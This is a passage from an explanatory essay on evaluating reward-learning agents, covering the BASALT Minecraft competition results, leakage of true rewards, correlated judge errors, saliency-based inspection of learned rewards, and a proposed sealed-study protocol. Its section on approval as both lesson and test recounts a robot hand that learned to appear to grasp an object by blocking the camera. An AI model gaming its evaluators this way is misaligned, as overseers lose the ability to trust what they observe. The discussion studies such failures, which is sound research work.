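Shah and colleagues wanted tasks for which a reward function would be hard to write, such as taking a scenic picture. Competitors received recordings of people doing each task and could use any method they liked, including writing their own reward function. But they could not take information from the simulator beyond what the organisers supplied, even during training. For example, a team could not look up whether its agent was in a village and reward it for being there. Shah and colleagues reasoned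 that such information would not be available in the real world. To enforce the rule, they planned to inspect the training code of the top entries and use it to retrain the agents.

The organisers ran the finished agents in new worlds. They then showed a judge videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and asked which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to those used in chess, turned these verdicts into a rating for each agent. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each rating x into

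(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' ratings on that task, and averaged the four results. Without the minimum of 1, tiny differences on a task that nobody could do might have decided the competition.

### The results so far

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. KAIROS won with 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The fourth team scored 0.05, and the organisers' own behavioural cloning agent scored −0.21. Even after thousands of comparisons, the organisers thought a second round of judging might change the order of the top three. KAIROS won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task; its average on the other three tasks was about −0.05.

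NotYourRL tried to learn a reward from preferences between clips. The team ran short of time, so a program supplied the preferences. It always favoured human demonstrations over the agent's clips, the agent's clips over random play, and later clips over earlier ones. The learned reward predicted more than 80% of the preferences on every task, but the team saw no improvement in the agent, which they could judge without an R*, so they left the learned reward out.

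In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a large model that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these average ratings:

| Player | Approach | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Expert play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts and trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar moments in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
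| voggite | Behavioural cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Demonstrations and preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Pre-training, then a reward from preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The judges were 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They had to pass a Minecraft quiz and explain each verdict. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. The judges called 28% to 44% of comparisons draws, depending on the task. The figure in 2021 was 80%, but both the agents and the judges had changed since then.

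*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes these verdicts and 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, so that researchers can compare a new agent with 17 earlier players. The judges also answered detailed questions, and their answers showed that GoUp came closer to the human players in creating a waterfall than in choosing a good spot for it or taking a good picture.

The tasks remain difficult for agents that learn. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent built around a model that generates video of how a person might continue the task. Mirror learns by trial and error which actions produce what the video shows. It found a cave in 82% of test worlds and made a waterfall in 36%, but it never completed a pen or a house. People succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. The 36% represents four successes in 11 test worlds, so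 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

Ryu and colleagues counted successes instead of asking judges to compare videos. By their count, GoUp built a house in 91% of worlds, close to the 100% that people achieved. But the judges in 2022 had rated GoUp's houses at 1.11 and the two human players' at 2.28 and 2.34. Counting successes is easier to repeat, though it seems to miss much of what the judges liked about the human players' houses.

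### How much leakage BASALT prevents

BASALT has no true reward, so researchers would find it much harder to tune their settings against one, as Shah points out in his newsletter. The tasks are also hard to complete with a program, so nearly all demonstrations have to come from people instead of agents trained on R*.

Both points are sound, but the first relies partly on cost. The 2022 verdicts cost $14,849, or about $870 for each of the 17 players. At that rate, choosing among 25 settings would cost about $22,000. A team that paid this would not be leaking anything, because a company could buy the same verdicts in real use. The team would still have to tell readers it had done this and get its final score from new verdicts.

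A team could also cheat by secretly reading the simulator's state to choose its settings, then writing only the chosen numbers into its code. Retraining the agent from that code would not reveal the cheating. The rules in *BEDD* allow researchers to read additional information from the simulator during development, as long as the finished agent sees only the screen. A researcher could therefore count the animals in each pen and tune on the count. *BEDD* also publishes the seeds that generate the test worlds, so designers could practise in those worlds.

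Cheaper judges would make tuning easier again. Shah explains that the organisers avoided automatic scoring because anyone could turn the score into a reward function. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4o to judge Minecraft videos and reports 91.5% alignment with human ratings at about an eighth of the cost. Its software lets researchers train agents on the scores. An agent trained or tuned this way needs a different judge for its final test. *BEDD* encourages automatic evaluation during development but requires human judges at the end.

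In *The Imitator Game* (2026), a robot benchmark, automatic success scores correlated at 0.86 with human judgements of the same simulated runs. That is a good reason to use the automatic score for routine comparisons. But the agreement may not last once agents train on the score, as the feeding robot's learned reward showed.

Human judging has other drawbacks. A second panel should reach similar conclusions but won't produce identical numbers. The ratings also depend on which agents took part, so nobody can tell whether GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 was better than KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021.

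Competitors also knew the tasks in advance, so GoUp could write fixed sequences of actions for building walls and doors. Knowing the tasks isn't leakage, because a company designing a robot also knows what the robot is for, but it means an agent can do well at BASALT without learning what people want. None of the top teams in 2021 used human feedback during training, and the two teams in the 2022 table that worked on learning from preferences scored slightly below the baseline.

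### When approval is both the lesson and the test

Without R*, the usual standard is human approval, which may also be what the method learned from. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. Elsewhere they describe a robot hand trained to grasp an object. Its trainers saw only flat images, so they couldn't tell whether the hand was at the object or in front of it, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight. Judges watching the same images would probably have approved too.

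Suppose trainers and judges each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. If the trainers missed a fault, the chance that the judges also miss it is

p + ρ · (1 − p).

Training tends to remove the faults that trainers notice, so the faults left in the finished agent are mostly ones they missed. If trainers and testers each miss 20% of faults, the testers will on average miss 20% of the faults the trainers missed when their misses are independent, and 84% when the correlation between their misses is 0.8. The approval rate can therefore be high because the testers make the same mistakes as the trainers.

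Shah and colleagues accept that BASALT's judges may be biased, but they don't consider this a major problem in a competition where everyone is trying to satisfy those judges. They add that in real applications, someone would need to check that the ratings reflect real value. The objection also applied less to BASALT's leading agents, which relied mainly on demonstrations and scripts and so had little opportunity to learn what judges overlook.

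One reply to Casper and colleagues is to use different people for the test. This helps with carelessness and personal taste. If five judges independently miss a fault 30% of the time, a majority will miss it only 16% of the time. But using different people doesn't help if all five judges see the same misleading image.

Giving judges more information can help with that. For the robot hand, a second camera might be enough. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) used judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours, and usually collected five ratings of each video. Giving judges more time helps less reliably. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. They consider the difficulty of evaluating learned rewards tractable, but people's inability to judge very hard tasks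 a fundamental limit of the approach.

A tester could also wait for outcomes that don't depend on a judge's approval, such as whether the robot hand can lift the object or whether a café customer finishes the drink. Outcomes can mislead too, since a polite customer may finish a bad cup of tea. But politeness is unrelated to the camera angle that can mislead a judge, so approval and outcomes are unlikely to miss the same faults. Waiting for outcomes helps much less with tasks whose results take years to appear.

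### Inspecting a learned reward

Another way to test a learned reward is to examine what it responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that a reward may be easier to understand than the agent that pursues it. They borrow the example of a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict each turn but knows the car will end up at the airport.

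The researchers started with saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward depends on each part of an image. They used the maps to guess what rule determined the reward, then tested their guesses by feeding altered images to the reward function.

In one experiment, an agent moved through a small grid to a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. R* gave 1 when the agent covered the block. The learned reward was a neural network that received images from before and after each step. To follow the true rule, it needed the first image to locate the block and the second to check whether the agent was on it. But the saliency map showed that it depended mainly on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible after the step. This worked just as well in training because the block disappeared only when the agent stood on it.

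The altered images confirmed the guess. When the researchers erased the block, the network returned nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, the network returned nearly 0, although the agent had just reached the first one.

Even so, agents trained on this reward did well in a new grid with goals in both corners. The reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative at other times, so reaching a goal was still worthwhile. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

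They also studied Atari games, blurring parts of the screen to see how the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the ball usually mattered most, but in Seaquest the score display did. Seaquest updates the score at the same time as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, so only the Seaquest network could use the display to predict the reward. When the researchers removed the display, the predicted reward in Seaquest became much noisier. An agent trained on this noisier reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on R*.

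Inspecting a learned reward can show that it depends on the wrong thing, but not how much this will affect behaviour. A large change in the reward's values, such as a change of scale, can leave the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that ranks coffee above tea makes a robot serve the wrong drink.

Michaud and colleagues also knew what rule to expect, because they had trained the networks directly on values of R*. Nobody has that advantage with real people, so inspecting a reward learned from a real customer requires judging which influences are mistakes. This is easy for a score display, which few people would care about for its own sake. But for the customer who often takes the left-hand cup, inspection could show that the learned reward is higher for cups on the left without showing whether the customer actually prefers them.

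### Keeping R* sealed in a simulated study

Researchers will still need simulated people when they want to measure a method's errors exactly. They could limit leakage by separating the person who knows R* from the people who design the method. Such a study might work as follows:

1. One researcher, the keeper, writes R* and the simulated person, and shows neither to the designers.
2. The designers develop their method on simulated people of their own, then hand over the code with every setting fixed, including the rule for when to stop training.
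3. The keeper runs the code once on several simulated people, along with a control that gets an uninformative reward, and publishes all the scores.
4. The keeper records every time anyone uses R*, for any purpose, and the paper reports the full record.

This combination is a proposal, but researchers have used some of its parts. BASALT's organisers acted somewhat like a keeper. They ran the final judging after entries had closed, and when they retrained the finalists' agents in 2022, they used their own contractors to give feedback, so the designers could not choose who gave it. *DexSuite* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, selects a saved copy of each agent by its success during training, then tests that copy again on three new seeds. For one method, the best score during training was 7 percentage points too high on average. The retest corrects for luck but doesn't seal R*, because success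 still determines which copy is retested.

A sealed study could catch the earlier failure with the customer who takes the left-hand cup out of habit. Designers who had tested their method only on matched simulators would not have allowed for this habit, so the method would fail if the keeper's customer had it. If the designers had written the customer themselves, they would probably have reported a perfect score.

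The record of uses helps readers interpret a good result. In the earlier tuning example, a score of 0.79 is unremarkable if the designers looked up 25 returns and reported the best. It is more notable if they looked up only one, because a randomly chosen setting would do as well about 3% of the time.

Repeated submissions would weaken the seal, because designers who can submit twenty versions and see each score are tuning on R* through the keeper. BASALT's 2021 public leaderboard, where volunteers compared agents during the competition, had too few votes to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The organisers recommended making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it. A sealed study should not have one, because an accurate leaderboard would give designers more information about R*.

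The keeper also has to write a believable person. Someone who has watched people order drinks would do this better than another value-learning specialist, who may share the designers' assumptions about how people choose.
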